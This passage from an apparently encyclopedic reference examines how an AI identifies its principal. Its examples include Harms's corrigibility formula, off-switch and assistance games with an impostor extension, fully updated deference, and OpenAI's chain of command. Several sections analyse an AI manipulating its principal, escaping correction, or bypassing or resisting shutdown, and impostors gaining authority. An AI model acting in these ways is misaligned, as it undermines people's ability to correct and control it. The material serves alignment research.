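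Both ideas of Alice lead to the same behaviour as long as the AI can't make such images, so no earlier test of its behaviour would show which one it has. The images are an extreme case. An intelligent AI might know several arguments that would each convince Alice of a different conclusion, and her opinion would then depend on which one it showed her.

The AI therefore has to distinguish between Alice changing her mind and someone manipulating her. If it mistakes a genuine change of mind for manipulation, it stops recognising her authority, and she can no longer correct it. It could also mistake some kinds of manipulation for genuine changes of mind. It would then be free to use them on her, and would have a reason to, because a principal whose preferences are easy to satisfy is easier to serve. Marcello thought CAST might still be a good trade-off, since it requires solving fewer philosophical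 problems than building an AI with good values of its own, but he doubted that we could leave this problem for AIs to solve.

Harms agreed that Marcello had found the least clear part of the plan. Harms had hoped that empowering people was the natural opposite of manipulating them, but this doesn't settle which person the AI is empowering. After seeing the images, Alice might have a great deal of power and use all of it for things she would once have opposed.

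### Measuring the principal's power

Harms had tried to express the idea mathematically. He measures a person's power by how much better things go, by the person's own values, when those values determine what the person does. If v is a rule that scores outcomes by Alice's values, d is the outcome when she acts on those values, and d′ is the outcome when she acts on values drawn at random, then

power = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)],

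where E stands for the expected value.

In his example, Alice is a queen who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite dish 90 per cent of the time and each of the others 5 per cent of the time. If her servants always bring what she orders, her meals are worth 0.9 × 80 + 0.05 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 70 on average. If random values determined her orders, all three dishes would be equally likely and her meals would be worth 13.3 on average, so her power is 70 − 13.3, or about 57. If the servants bring the right dish only 70 per cent of the time and each wrong one 15 per cent of the time, her power falls to about 31.

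Now suppose the servants ignore Alice's orders, read from her face that pizza is her favourite dish, and always bring it. She gets what she likes, but her power is zero. The calculation keeps her order the same and changes the tastes her face reveals. The servants would then bring whatever dish suited those tastes, so her order makes no difference. Her power is also zero if an AI gets her to order pizza whatever her tastes are, because then her values make no difference to the order.

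The measure has a gap, because an AI could replace Alice's values with others and then give her a great deal of power to act on the new ones. Harms therefore multiplies two quantities:

corrigibility = empowerment × similarity.

Empowerment is the increase in Alice's expected power compared with a world in which the AI does nothing. Similarity is 1 if the probabilities of her having various values are the same as in that world, and falls towards 0 as the two sets of probabilities diverge.

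As Harms recognised, the second factor discourages too much. If Alice asks the AI to teach her some philosophy and the lessons change her values, the AI's score falls, and it may even have a reason to make her unlearn them. One commenter noted that the factor also seems to stop the AI from protecting her. If Mallory would have brainwashed Alice had the AI done nothing, keeping her values as they are counts as changing them. Harms agreed, and added that the AI might manipulate her on Mallory's behalf. He suggested comparing Alice's values only with what they would be if the AI froze for a moment. The AI could then build her a fortress, at her request, without losing points for the influences it later kept out.

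In 2025 Harms found a worse flaw. An AI can get a high power score by making the first term large or the second term small. Alice's actions match her actual values in the second term but usually don't in the first. An AI could therefore score well by making the world terrible whenever her actions match her values and pleasant whenever they don't. Because people's actions usually do match their values, this would make the real world terrible. Harms now regards the formula as a cautionary tale. Marcello's objection is also unanswered again, because Harms's only attempt to answer it was part of the formula.

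Harms still thinks corrigibility is the right target, but he has lost confidence in the basin, the idea that a nearly corrigible AI can be improved step by step until it is fully corrigible. Two AIs may be almost equally corrigible but have completely different designs, so fixing the last flaw may require building a new AI rather than adjusting the old one. He also expects visible signs of trouble to disappear long before an AI is safe. A mistaken idea of who the principal is would be a good example of a hidden flaw, since it may show no signs until the AI can manipulate people.

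### Threats, drink and new tastes

Although the formula fails as a goal, the idea behind it helps with the robber who forces Alice to order a transfer. She would give the same order whether or not she wanted him to have the money, so the order isn't evidence that she does, though it is good evidence that she doesn't want him to hurt her. An assistant that knows about the robber should work out what will keep her safe. Alice could also have agreed with it in advance on a harmless-sounding code word that means "Stall him and call the police." If she used it, the assistant would follow her earlier instruction instead of her later order to transfer the money.

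Drinking weakens Alice's judgement without putting anyone else in control. Potham and Harms attach short stories to their paper to teach language models what corrigible behaviour is. In one, the principal gets drunk every Friday, which makes them temporarily less able to correct the agent. The agent could secretly give them a drug that removes the desire to drink, and it expects they would later be glad. Instead, it offers them the drug, and they refuse. The story doesn't count the principal's later approval as permission, which is the right result if an AI can produce that approval.

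The story doesn't settle whether the agent should obey orders the principal gives while drunk. If Alice stops being the principal when she is drunk, nobody can correct the AI during that time, and it could escape correction by keeping her drunk. If she keeps her full authority, anyone who gets her drunk can influence the AI. An assistant could limit both problems by following orders that are easy to undo, such as a request for a pizza, and holding others, such as a transfer of 5,000 pounds, until the morning. It should also switch itself off whenever she asks, even if she is drunk.

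Changed tastes are harder because there may be no sober Alice to wait for. This example is original to this reference. Alice loves opera, but tickets are scarce. Her assistant could leave her tastes alone, or it could spend a year steering her towards quiz shows, which are always on. The table rates each plan out of 100.

| Plan | By her present tastes | By the tastes she will have in a year |
|---|---|---|
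| Leave her tastes alone | 60 | 60 |
| Steer her towards quiz shows | 20 | 95 |

An assistant that judges outcomes by Alice's future tastes will try to change those tastes. One that judges by her present tastes won't, just as the repaired planner discussed earlier scores the future by today's reward function. But it may hide a book that would persuade her to give up opera, because by her present tastes that would be a loss. A third assistant might change her tastes only if she would approve both before and after the change. It could help her if she wants to stop wanting to gamble, but it could never introduce her to anything whose value she can't yet see, as good teachers often do.

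Harms doesn't think the AI should choose among these policies for the principal. Suppose that on Monday Harms wants to be someone who will want to exercise on Tuesday, but he is wary of letting an AI rearrange his brain. A corrigible AI should follow his instructions and not act on the wish, even if his wariness is unjustified. The AI then doesn't have to decide which of his desires is the real one, but it still has to notice when its advice is shaping his instructions.

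### Monday's orders and Tuesday's

When Alice contradicts herself, the later order normally wins, but Harms lists why the present should have this priority over the past as an open question. An AI can't serve only Alice as she is at this instant, because every order takes time to arrive. A 2026 forum post, which Harms encouraged its writer to publish, concludes that the AI serves Alice as she is at different times, as though these Alices were a small team. If she tells her assistant on Monday to keep the house clean all week and on Tuesday to cook dinner, it should clean up after dinner so that it follows both orders.

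One of Harms's readers worried about an AI that cared only about Monday's Alice. On Monday, it might alter itself so that on Tuesday it would still serve Monday's Alice, whatever Tuesday's Alice said. Harms replied that a corrigible agent would tell Alice about the problem and ask whether she wanted to fix it.

The rule that the latest order wins also has exceptions. On Thursday, Alice might say, "Don't send anyone money on Friday night, whatever I tell you." If a new order on Friday cancels this one, she can't protect herself against her own bad judgement, but if nothing she says on Friday can cancel it, she is stuck when she really needs to send money. Homer's Ulysses had the same problem when he told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him until they had passed the Sirens. His order worked because it had a clear end. Alice could similarly say that Thursday's order ends at breakfast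 on Saturday, or that she can cancel it only after a two-hour wait.

Harms also asks whether an AI should give any weight today to an order it expects Alice to give tomorrow. Doing so would often be useful, but an AI that gave such orders enough weight could end up defending itself against the present Alice for the sake of the future Alice, as in the fourth mistake.

### Does a team have one will?

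The same post argues that a team's orders can conflict in two ways, because its members may disagree at one time as well as over time. Suppose five people vote in turn on whether an AI should do A or B, and only the last votes for B. If the AI treats the team like a single person and follows the latest order, it does B, against the wishes of four members. If they vote in the reverse order, it does A. The post proposes that the AI treat votes as simultaneous if the members intend them as parts of one decision, and let later decisions override earlier ones. Someone still has to determine when the voting is over. If a member who loses can call a new vote after the others have gone home, the AI will again follow whoever voted last.

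Even a fair vote may not reveal a single will. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that majority preferences can go round in a circle. Suppose three partners want to open an office:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Leeds | York | Hull |
| Bob | York | Hull | Leeds |
| Carol | Hull | Leeds | York |

Two of the three prefer Leeds to York, two prefer York to Hull, and two prefer Hull to Leeds. If they first choose between Leeds and York and then compare the winner with Hull, Hull wins. If they start with York and Hull, Leeds wins, and if they start with Hull and Leeds, York wins. An assistant that sets the order of the votes can therefore make any of the three cities win without lying or changing anyone's mind.

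Harms would have the AI serve the team's consensus, which avoids the circle but doesn't settle what the AI should do when the members disagree. In the stories by Potham and Harms, one member wants the agent to mass-produce a new drug and another forbids it. The agent can't obey both, so it chooses the option with less impact and doesn't make the drug. This rule favors whichever member wants nothing to happen. In another story, a drunk member threatens a colleague with a knife. The agent disarms him to protect the team's ability to correct it, which an injury to the colleague would reduce, and because some members would consider it a mistake not to intervene.

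Two further stories are harder to reconcile. When asked to stop treating one member as part of its principal, the agent refuses unless everyone agrees and understands the consequences. But when one member orders it to shut down so that he can alter its mind on his own, it warns the others and then obeys. Shutting it down may therefore let him remove the others from the principal, which he couldn't do by ordering the agent to exclude them. The reason for obeying is that an AI that refuses to shut down whenever it suspects a power struggle is dangerous too. But the team's control then depends on the other members reading the warning in time. Potham and Harms leave systems with several principals to future research.

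### Companies and offices

Alice might also be the head of a company whose assistant serves the company and not her. If the board dismisses her at noon on Friday, an order she gives at eleven may be the company's, but the same order at one o'clock is not. Even before noon, only some of her orders are the company's. She may be entitled to buy computers but not to sell the business, and when she asks for flowers for her mother, she is speaking for herself.

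The company is the principal by identity here, but it can speak only through people, so the assistant needs to determine who may speak for it on a given matter. Recognising Alice's face is only part of this. The assistant also has to find and interpret the relevant contracts, board minutes and company rules.

If the assistant's principal is whoever heads the company, it should serve Bob once he succeeds Alice. Alice's order to pay suppliers within 30 days stays in force until Bob changes it, because it was the company's order, but her private wishes don't carry over. If the assistant had belonged to Alice personally, Bob would have no claim on it.

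Harms's agent follows a different rule when its principal dies. It leaves a note, finishes any task it was doing, and goes into a coma. It does the same if the principal is missing for a long time without explanation, and it serves a successor only if the principal appointed one. This suits a personal assistant, since an AI that looked for a new principal by itself might choose a bad one. For a company it would be absurd, because an office can be empty for a week without the company ceasing to exist, and the rules, not the previous holder, usually determine who comes next. The rules may also fail to give an answer, for example if two groups of directors each claim to have dismissed the other. An assistant could then continue with routine payments and refuse anything irreversible until the dispute was over. (Whether the person who holds an office has a right to it is a separate question.)

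If the principal is an office, the AI has another way to get a principal who is easy to please. It can help change who holds the office, whereas with a particular person like Alice it would have to change her mind. In a company, for instance, it could write favourable summaries of the candidate who asks the fewest questions.

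## What do assistance games and off-switch models assume about who the human is?

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that helps a person whose goals it doesn't know. It fits Christiano's picture of an assistant better than a reward channel does, because the machine's aim refers to the person, and the person's actions are only evidence of what they want. Researchers have used these games to argue that a machine unsure of our goals will let us switch it off. The argument requires that the person at the switch be the one whose goals the machine is supposed to serve, which is true in these games by definition.

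### A player called H

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the basic game. It has two players, a "human or principal", H, and a robot, R, and the definition has the following parts:

- a set of states that the world can be in;
- a set of actions for H and another for R;
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and both players' actions;
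- a set of possible values for θ, a parameter that stands for what H wants;
- a reward function, which gives a number for each combination of state, actions and θ;
- a probability distribution over the starting state and θ;
- a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.

At the start, chance determines the state and θ. H sees θ, but R doesn't. At every step both players see the state, choose their actions, see what the other did, and receive the same reward. Since the reward depends on θ, R can do well only by finding out what H wants.

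In this definition, H is both the person whose wishes count and the source of the human actions that R observes. R never has to work out that these are the same person, because every human action it sees is H's by definition. Inside the game, the earlier definitions of the principal by identity and by channel therefore always pick out the same person.

In one of the paper's examples, H and R make office supplies. H values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She first makes two items, and R then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose R considers every value of θ equally likely and expects H to make whatever she values most. If she makes two paperclips, R concludes that θ is above 0.5, estimates it at 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips. This is a mistake if θ is 0.52, because 90 paperclips are then worth 46.8 to her and 50 of each are worth 50. She would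 do better to make one of each. Those are worth 0.04 less to her than two paperclips, but a robot that understands what she is doing will then make 50 of each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a human who acts as if the robot weren't there does not, in general, teach it in the best way.

Now suppose that Alice's θ is 0.9, and that Mallory makes two staples at Alice's bench while Alice is at lunch. (This variation is original to this reference.) The robot assumes Alice made the staples and makes 90 more, which are worth 9 to her, whereas 90 paperclips would have been worth 81. The robot's reasoning is correct given its built-in assumptions, because the game doesn't include the possibility that someone else made the staples.

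The assumption also makes the mathematics easier. Because θ is the only thing H knows that R doesn't, one can reduce the game to a planning problem for a single agent that tracks the state and R's beliefs about θ. If Mallory might be acting in H's place, R would also need beliefs about who is acting. The players would also no longer share a reward, since Mallory wants something else.

### The off-switch game

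*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied the same idea to shutdown. R is considering an action without knowing U, the action's value to H. It can act at once, bypassing H; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or tell H its plan and wait. If it waits, H either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Let π(U) be the probability that H lets R go ahead when the action is worth U. R's incentive to wait is then

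Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0},

which is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative. A rational H allows the action if it is good for her and stops it if it is bad. Waiting therefore keeps the good outcomes and removes the bad ones, so Δ is never negative.

For example, suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting for a rational H is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so R has an incentive of 4 to wait.

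This incentive depends on both R's uncertainty and H's judgement. R would have no reason to wait for lightning that might cut its power, because lightning is as likely to strike when the action is good as when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also imagine a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler on the way to preschool. They argue that the car shouldn't give the toddler an off switch, because a child that young could hardly tell what was wrong with the driving.

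But the toddler may not be the car's principal, since a parent presumably ordered the trip. In the model, H is whoever can reach the switch, so whether the car should defer depends on that person's competence rather than their authority. This gives the right answer for the toddler but would give the wrong one for a hijacker who reasons well. The paper mentions adding a second human as one of several complications for future work.

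### An impostor at the switch

The following extension of the game is original to this reference. Suppose that with probability q the person at the switch is Mallory, who allows the action only if it harms Alice. R still aims to do what is good for Alice. It can't tell who is at the switch before it chooses, and if it waits, it has to accept that person's decision.

If Alice is at the switch, waiting is worth 6, as before. If Mallory is there, he stops the good action and allows the harmful one, so waiting is worth 0.4 × (−10) = −4. Overall, waiting is worth

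(1 − q) × 6 + q × (−4) = 6 − 10q.

Acting at once is still worth 2, so R should wait only while q is below 0.4. If q is 0.5, waiting is worth 1, so R does best by bypassing the switch, even though Alice is there half of the time and would have judged correctly.

The limit is 0.4 because, when q = 0.4, a press of the switch leaves R with even odds that the action is good. The chance that Alice is there and stops a harmful action is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the chance that Mallory is there and stops a good one is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If q is any higher, the action is still more likely than not to benefit Alice after a press, so R has a reason to carry on.

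The limit on q depends on the impostor. If letting the impostor decide is worth v to Alice, R should wait while q is below 4 / (6 − v).

| What the impostor does | v | Value of waiting | R should wait while q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allows only the harmful action | −4 | 6 − 10q | 0.4 |
| Always switches R off | 0 | 6 − 6q | 0.67 |
| Presses at random, half of the time | 1 | 6 − 5q | 0.8 |
| Never presses | 2 | 6 − 4q | 1 |

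If an impostor never presses the off switch, R acts just as it would have without asking, so it loses nothing by asking. A vandal who always switches R off stops it from carrying out good plans but can't make it do harm. An impostor who wants to use R for their own ends weakens its reason to defer the most.

The limit also depends on how confident R is. Let p be the probability that the action is good, and suppose the action still gains or loses 10. Against the impostor who allows only harm, waiting is worth 10p − 10q and acting is worth 20p − 10. If p is above 0.5, R should therefore wait only while q is below 1 − p, that is, while an impostor is less likely than a mistake in its own plan. If R is 99 per cent sure of its plan, it has no reason to wait once the chance of an impostor reaches 1 per cent. As R learns more about Alice's wishes, it also has to get better at recognising her, or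 it will stop waiting for her decision.

All of this assumes that R's principal is Alice, even when someone else is at the switch. If R's principal is instead whoever is at the switch, U stands for that person's interests, and the original theorem applies unchanged. R then always has a reason to wait for a rational person's decision, and the reason is the same whether that person is Alice or Mallory.

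### Unreliable humans

Researchers have loosened several assumptions of these games, starting with the assumption that H is rational. *The Off-Switch Game* itself includes a "noisily rational" H, who allows the action with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), where a higher β means worse judgement. If β is 10 in the example above, H makes the wrong decision about 27 per cent of the time, and waiting is worth 6 − 10 × 0.27 = 3.3. This is the formula for the malicious impostor with H's error rate in place of q, so for this one decision, Alice's errors reduce the value of waiting in the same way as the chance that H is Mallory.

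A noisy Alice and an impostor like Mallory differ once the stakes rise. If the action is worth +100 or −100, Alice gets it wrong only about once in 22,000 decisions, because she is more careful when more is at stake. Mallory is no less likely to be at the switch when the stakes are high, and may well be more likely. A designer therefore can't allow for impostors just by assuming that Alice is somewhat unreliable.

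*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) handles a player's uncertainty about the rules in the standard way, by having Nature draw them at random from a distribution that both players know. In that paper Nature draws the value of the action, and the impostor extension simply has it draw the person at the switch too. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) criticises the earlier treatment as artificial because it models an irrational human as someone who minimises utility. That model fits a malicious Mallory exactly, though it is an odd way to describe a confused Alice, so the mathematics for an impostor has existed for years as a model of bad judgement.

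Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that receives an order at each step and can choose to disobey. They prove that if the human is not perfectly rational, the best robot infers her preferences from her orders and sometimes overrules her. This robot does better than one that always obeys, but the advantage can disappear if its model of her is wrong. In simulations, robots whose models left out some things the human cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than blindly obedient ones, whereas robots whose models also included irrelevant things erred towards obedience.

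The proposed remedy is a trial period. In the simulations, the robot obeys the first ten orders and checks how many its model can explain. If too many are left unexplained, the robot concludes that its model is wrong and keeps obeying.

Suppose, however, that Mallory gives some of those ten orders. They will probably make little sense as evidence of what Alice wants, and the robot will respond by obeying every order from then on. Strange orders may mean that the robot has misunderstood Alice, which is a reason to obey more, or that someone else is giving them, which is a reason to obey less. Milli and colleagues begin with the example of a self-driving car that should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident, yet their model assumes that every order comes from H.

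### Errors in the machine's model

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, is more pessimistic about the effects of designers' mistakes. In one of Carey's games, the robot has a 10 per cent chance of having a faulty reward function because of a programmer's sign error. Half of the time, the faulty robot chooses a plan that it values at 54 but that is worth −50 to the human. This happens in 5 per cent of games and lowers her average payoff by 2.5, which is more than all the other games can add to it.

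Giving her a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot is sure that its plan is good and ignores the command. If the designers hard-code obedience to the command, her expected reward rises to 0.9, but the problem returns if the robot can avoid situations where she could give it. Carey therefore recommends a small module, simple enough to verify rigorously, that watches for shutdown commands and works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about whether these machines' treatment of a shutdown command as evidence is a feature or a bug, and cites Milli and colleagues for the first view and Carey for the second.

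A machine that is certain Alice is at the switch, when it might be Mallory, has a faulty model in Carey's sense, though Carey doesn't discuss this case. In a similar example from Carey, a robot represents a better action and a worse one as the same action. It predicts the human's choices perfectly, so it finds no sign of a fault, and then always performs the worse action. A robot that represented "Alice ordered this" and "somebody ordered this" in the same way would find nothing wrong with its predictions either.

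Carey's module would guarantee that a command leads to shutdown, but not that the command came from Alice. This may be good enough for an off switch. Factories let anyone press the emergency stop, and in the table above, the impostor who always switches R off harms Alice only by depriving her of R's help. But it would be dangerous to let anyone order a money transfer.

### When the machine has nothing left to learn

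The best-known objection to the off-switch argument is the problem of fully updated deference. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and targets the research programme of Stuart Russell, a co-author of both 2016 papers. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI that has learned the wrong goal, to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI would serve this goal better by resisting shutdown, finding out that the colour is red, and making red paperclips than by letting people switch it off, even though they know the colour and it doesn't. Its uncertainty gives it a reason to get information from people, which it can do without obeying them.

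Russell replied that a method for learning human values is real progress even if it doesn't deliver them immediately. If someone asks for the square root of a trillion-digit number, a proven algorithm is much better than a guess. Yudkowsky agreed that this could help build an AI that never needs correction, but not one that accepts it, because if the method leads to the wrong goal, the AI still does best by extracting the information and pursuing that goal. Russell also maintained that an AI that started with weak assumptions and revised them gradually would let itself be switched off, for the reasons in the original paper. But no amount of evidence will lead the AI to the right goal unless that goal is among the possibilities it considers at the start.

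The post sets aside the fact that there is more than one human, but the objection gets stronger if the machine may be facing the wrong one. In the earlier example, suppose R has found out whether the action is worth +10 or −10. If the action is good, R gets 10 whether it acts or waits for Alice, who will approve. If it is harmful, R gets 0 whether it switches itself off or waits. R is therefore indifferent, and a designer could at least have it wait whenever its options tie. But a 1 per cent chance that the human is the malicious Mallory makes waiting the worse option in both cases. Waiting is then worth 9.9 if the action is good, because he would block it, and −0.1 if it is harmful, because he would allow it.

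 R therefore does slightly better by not waiting in either case, so its reason to defer runs out before it has finished learning.

### Partial information and several humans

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the machine knows. In its main example, the human, H, wants the machine, R, to delete some files. H knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and R knows whether the code it has obtained is the older or newer kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

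| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If R always waits, H does best by allowing the code only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If R runs older code without asking and waits only when it has newer code, the average rises to 1.75. So H is better off when R bypasses her half of the time, even though she is perfectly rational. Garber and colleagues also show that giving H more information, or letting R send her a limited message, can make R wait less often.

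Adding the identity of the person at the switch to the facts that R can't observe would conflict with two of Garber and colleagues' assumptions. They assume that both players have the same payoff and know the structure of the game, and neither is true if Mallory may be playing as H. Carey and Everitt prove in *Human Control* (2023) that under four conditions a machine in an assistance game never stays on when a vigilant human would have switched it off. One condition is that the human doesn't ask for shutdown when it isn't needed, which rules out the vandal from the table above.

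Games with several humans come closest to the question of identity. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), a robot watches several people act, infers what each wants, and then maximises some combination of their payoffs, such as the sum. This gives people a reason to mislead the robot. In a simulation, one person's best strategy was to act naturally when the other person had similar tastes, but to mislead the robot when their tastes differed.

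A theorem of Allan Gibbard's implies that it is hard to stop people from misleading the robot about their preferences. If people care little about the payoff from the demonstrations themselves, any deterministic rule that gives everyone a strategy that is best whatever the others do must either allow at most two outcomes or let one person decide. Fickinger and colleagues therefore studied cases where people get real rewards from what they do while the robot is watching, so that a misleading demonstration loses them some of those rewards. In a follow-up with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) found that people reveal their preferences straightforwardly if they obtain a large enough share of the rewards through their own work.

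People in these games can lie about what they want but not about who they are. The robot knows how many principals there are, and every demonstration comes from one of them. In one version, each person's payoffs over the options add up to 1, so that nobody counts for more by having stronger feelings. This doesn't stop someone from gaining influence by pretending to be two people. In an example original to this reference, suppose Alice and Bob each value a garden at 0.8 and a car park at 0.2, while Mallory values the car park at 1 and the garden at 0. The garden wins by 1.6 to 1.4. If Mallory registers a second time under another name, the car park wins by 2.4 to 1.6, even though he has been honest about what he wants.

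### Deference without a reason

In all the games so far, R defers because it expects a better result. One can also build deference into what the machine values, as Harms does when he makes corrigibility an AI's only goal. Nayebi (2026), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives formal guarantees for a design of this kind. The agent has five aims:

1. to wait for human approval;
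2. to keep the off switch working;
3. to tell the truth;
4. to avoid irreversible side effects;
5. to do its task.

The weights on these aims differ enough that success at the task can never make up for failing to wait. Nayebi proves that the best policy for such an agent is always to wait, whatever the agent and the human know and however irrational the human is. If the agent has learned its aims imperfectly, the probability of a failure stays below a limit that grows with the size of the errors.

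This agent would wait at every value of q in the impostor game. Alice can therefore always stop it when she is at the switch. Mallory can also stop it when he is there, and he can approve the action that harms her. If the probability that he is at the switch is above 0.6, Alice would be better off on average with the agent switched off. Nayebi's definition of failure covers acting without approval, lying and causing irreversible effects, but it doesn't cover waiting for the wrong person.

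A separate theorem shows that the agent benefits the human if the overseer is vigilant, meaning that they always switch the agent off when they expect its action to be worse than shutdown. Alice does this, but Mallory does the reverse, so the theorem doesn't apply to him. The guarantee of obedience still holds, whoever the overseer is.

Nayebi considers attackers who overwrite the agent's values. He proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary hacked agent will ever misbehave, although one can check its behaviour over a limited number of steps. But an attacker who can take the overseer's place doesn't need to change the agent.

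### Is this a fair idealisation?

In all the works discussed here, the machine has no doubt about which human it is dealing with. This needn't be a fault, since models leave things out so that we can study what remains. The original assistance game also assumes that both players see the state of the world perfectly, which no real robot does. *The Off-Switch Game* compares its model to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a simple game that stands in for more complicated situations, and lists deception and physical coercion among the complications it leaves out. We could leave the question of identity to security engineers, who can use passwords and keys to make q small. If they reduce it to 0.001, waiting is worth 5.99 in the example instead of 6, and the original conclusion still holds.

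That is a good defence when the machine is as unsure of its plan as it is in the example, but it is weaker for a machine that is 99.9 per cent sure, for which even a 0.001 chance of an impostor is too high. Mallory can also choose when to act. An engineer may measure how often impostors reach the switch on an average day, but the relevant probability is that one is there just after R has announced a plan that Mallory wants carried out. The comparison with perception is also less reassuring than it seems, because the main result changed when Garber and colleagues dropped the assumption that the human sees everything.

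Putting identity into the model would also give the machine a reason to check who is at the switch, which the existing games leave out. Suppose R can find out for certain before it decides whether to wait. It will wait if Alice is there and act on its own judgement if Mallory is, which gives an expected value of (1 − q) × 6 + q × 2 = 6 − 4q. If q is 0.1, this comes to 5.6, compared with 5 for waiting without a check, so R should be willing to give up as much as 0.6 to find out. The check is worth nothing when q is zero, as in the standard game, and is worth most, 2.4, when q is 0.4, where waiting and acting without a check would be equally good.

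## How do deployed AI systems decide whose instructions count?

The definition of an assistance game specifies which human is H, so the robot never has to find out. A deployed language model has no such definition to rely on. The text it receives may come from the company that trained it, a business that built a product on it, the person using the product, or a stranger's web page, and any of this text may contain instructions. AI companies handle this by labelling each piece of text and training the model to give some labels more weight than others.

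### One stream of text

A language model works on a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the application (the software that connects the model to people and programs) has to combine separate messages into one sequence. In an example from an early edition of OpenAI's rulebook for models (OpenAI, 2024), a message opens with a special token, followed by the name of a role. Further special tokens mark the recipient, the start of the content and the end of the turn. The role is therefore part of the same sequence as the words it labels.

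OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a later edition of that rulebook, has five roles. If Alice's payment assistant ran on an OpenAI model, the application would label its messages like this:

- system: messages that OpenAI adds;
- developer: instructions from the business that built the app;
- user: whatever Alice types, and any other data that has no better place;
- assistant: the model's own earlier replies;
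- tool: results from programs, such as her bank balance or the text of a web page.

The application assigns each message a role, and the model can't change it. This gives some protection against impostors. If Mallory types into the app that he is the developer, his message still has the user role. But the role records only where the application put the text, so it identifies the sender correctly only if the application put the text in the right place.

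The labels also leave out a good deal. Developers can send any sequence of messages, including "assistant" messages that the model never wrote. The model has no way to determine whether there is an end user distinct from the developer, or what that user sees on the screen. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that were built around one person and came to involve several. It notes that standard chat formats represent human input through a single "user" role. If Alice, her husband and their two children all talk to a speaker in the kitchen, the model may receive four people's wishes as one user's.

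### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI gives every instruction a level of authority, and a higher level overrides a lower one. From the top, the levels are:

1. Root: fixed rules in the *Model Spec* itself, mostly prohibitions, which no message can override.
2. System: rules that OpenAI sets and can vary through system messages, for example to suit the user's age.
3. Developer: instructions from customers who build on OpenAI's models.
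4. User: instructions from end users.
5. Guideline: defaults that context alone can override. A request to talk like a pirate is enough to lift the default against swearing.

In OpenAI's Model Spec, the Root and System levels had equal authority until September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company then gave Root its current name and ranked it above System. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the whole document around five values. thezvi compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

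To apply the chain, the model starts with every instruction in the *Model Spec* and in the unquoted plain text of system, developer and user messages. It then discards any that conflict with the letter or intent of a higher-level instruction, any that a later message at the same level has replaced, and any that look like mistakes. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives the example of a user who asks for help making a bomb, which is against a rule that users can't override. If a user asks to be insulted for fun, however, the model should generally comply, because the policy against abuse has less authority than the request.

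The rule that a later message overrides an earlier one at the same level brings back the problem of Ulysses and the mast. As thezvi describes the 2026 text, a user may tell the model not to let them order sweets on impulse. If they later ask for a lava cake, the model should check with them first, but if they ask for it "even though I told you not to", the model should order it. thezvi would prefer to let users bind themselves more tightly.

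Tool results, quoted text, images, attachments and the model's own earlier messages carry no authority by default. The model may use them as information but should ignore any instructions in them unless someone with authority has delegated authority to them. Alice could do this by telling her assistant to follow the instructions in an attached file. Since October 2025 the *Model Spec* has also allowed relevant tool outputs to have implicit authority in some cases, when this fits what the user intends and avoids unintended side effects. If Alice asks the assistant to repair a program and the error message recommends restarting it, the assistant can restart it without asking her first.

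These rules settle the three cases involving Alice's 5,000 pounds. When Mallory logs in with her password, his order arrives in the user slot, so it has a user's authority. When the robber forces her to log in, her order has the same authority. When she texts from a stranger's phone, the application would probably fetch the text through a tool, so her request would have no authority even though she wrote it. She could have prevented this by telling the assistant in advance to act on any text containing an agreed code word. The code word would work as a credential only because she had set it up in an earlier message in the user slot.

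In a conversation, the chain of command mostly defines the principal by the channel a message arrives through. But OpenAI also describes the levels in terms of people and organisations. Only OpenAI can supply system-level instructions, a developer is a customer, and a user is someone who uses a product. OpenAI connects the two definitions by describing a message's role as the field that "specifies the source of each message". The definitions agree as long as the application labels every message correctly, but they can conflict if an intruder gets access to the system slot. His message has system authority if the label decides, but not if only OpenAI can supply system-level instructions.

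Root authority is the exception because no message channel confers it. Root rules come only from the *Model Spec*, which OpenAI trains its models to follow, so an impostor would have to change the document or the training to gain that authority.

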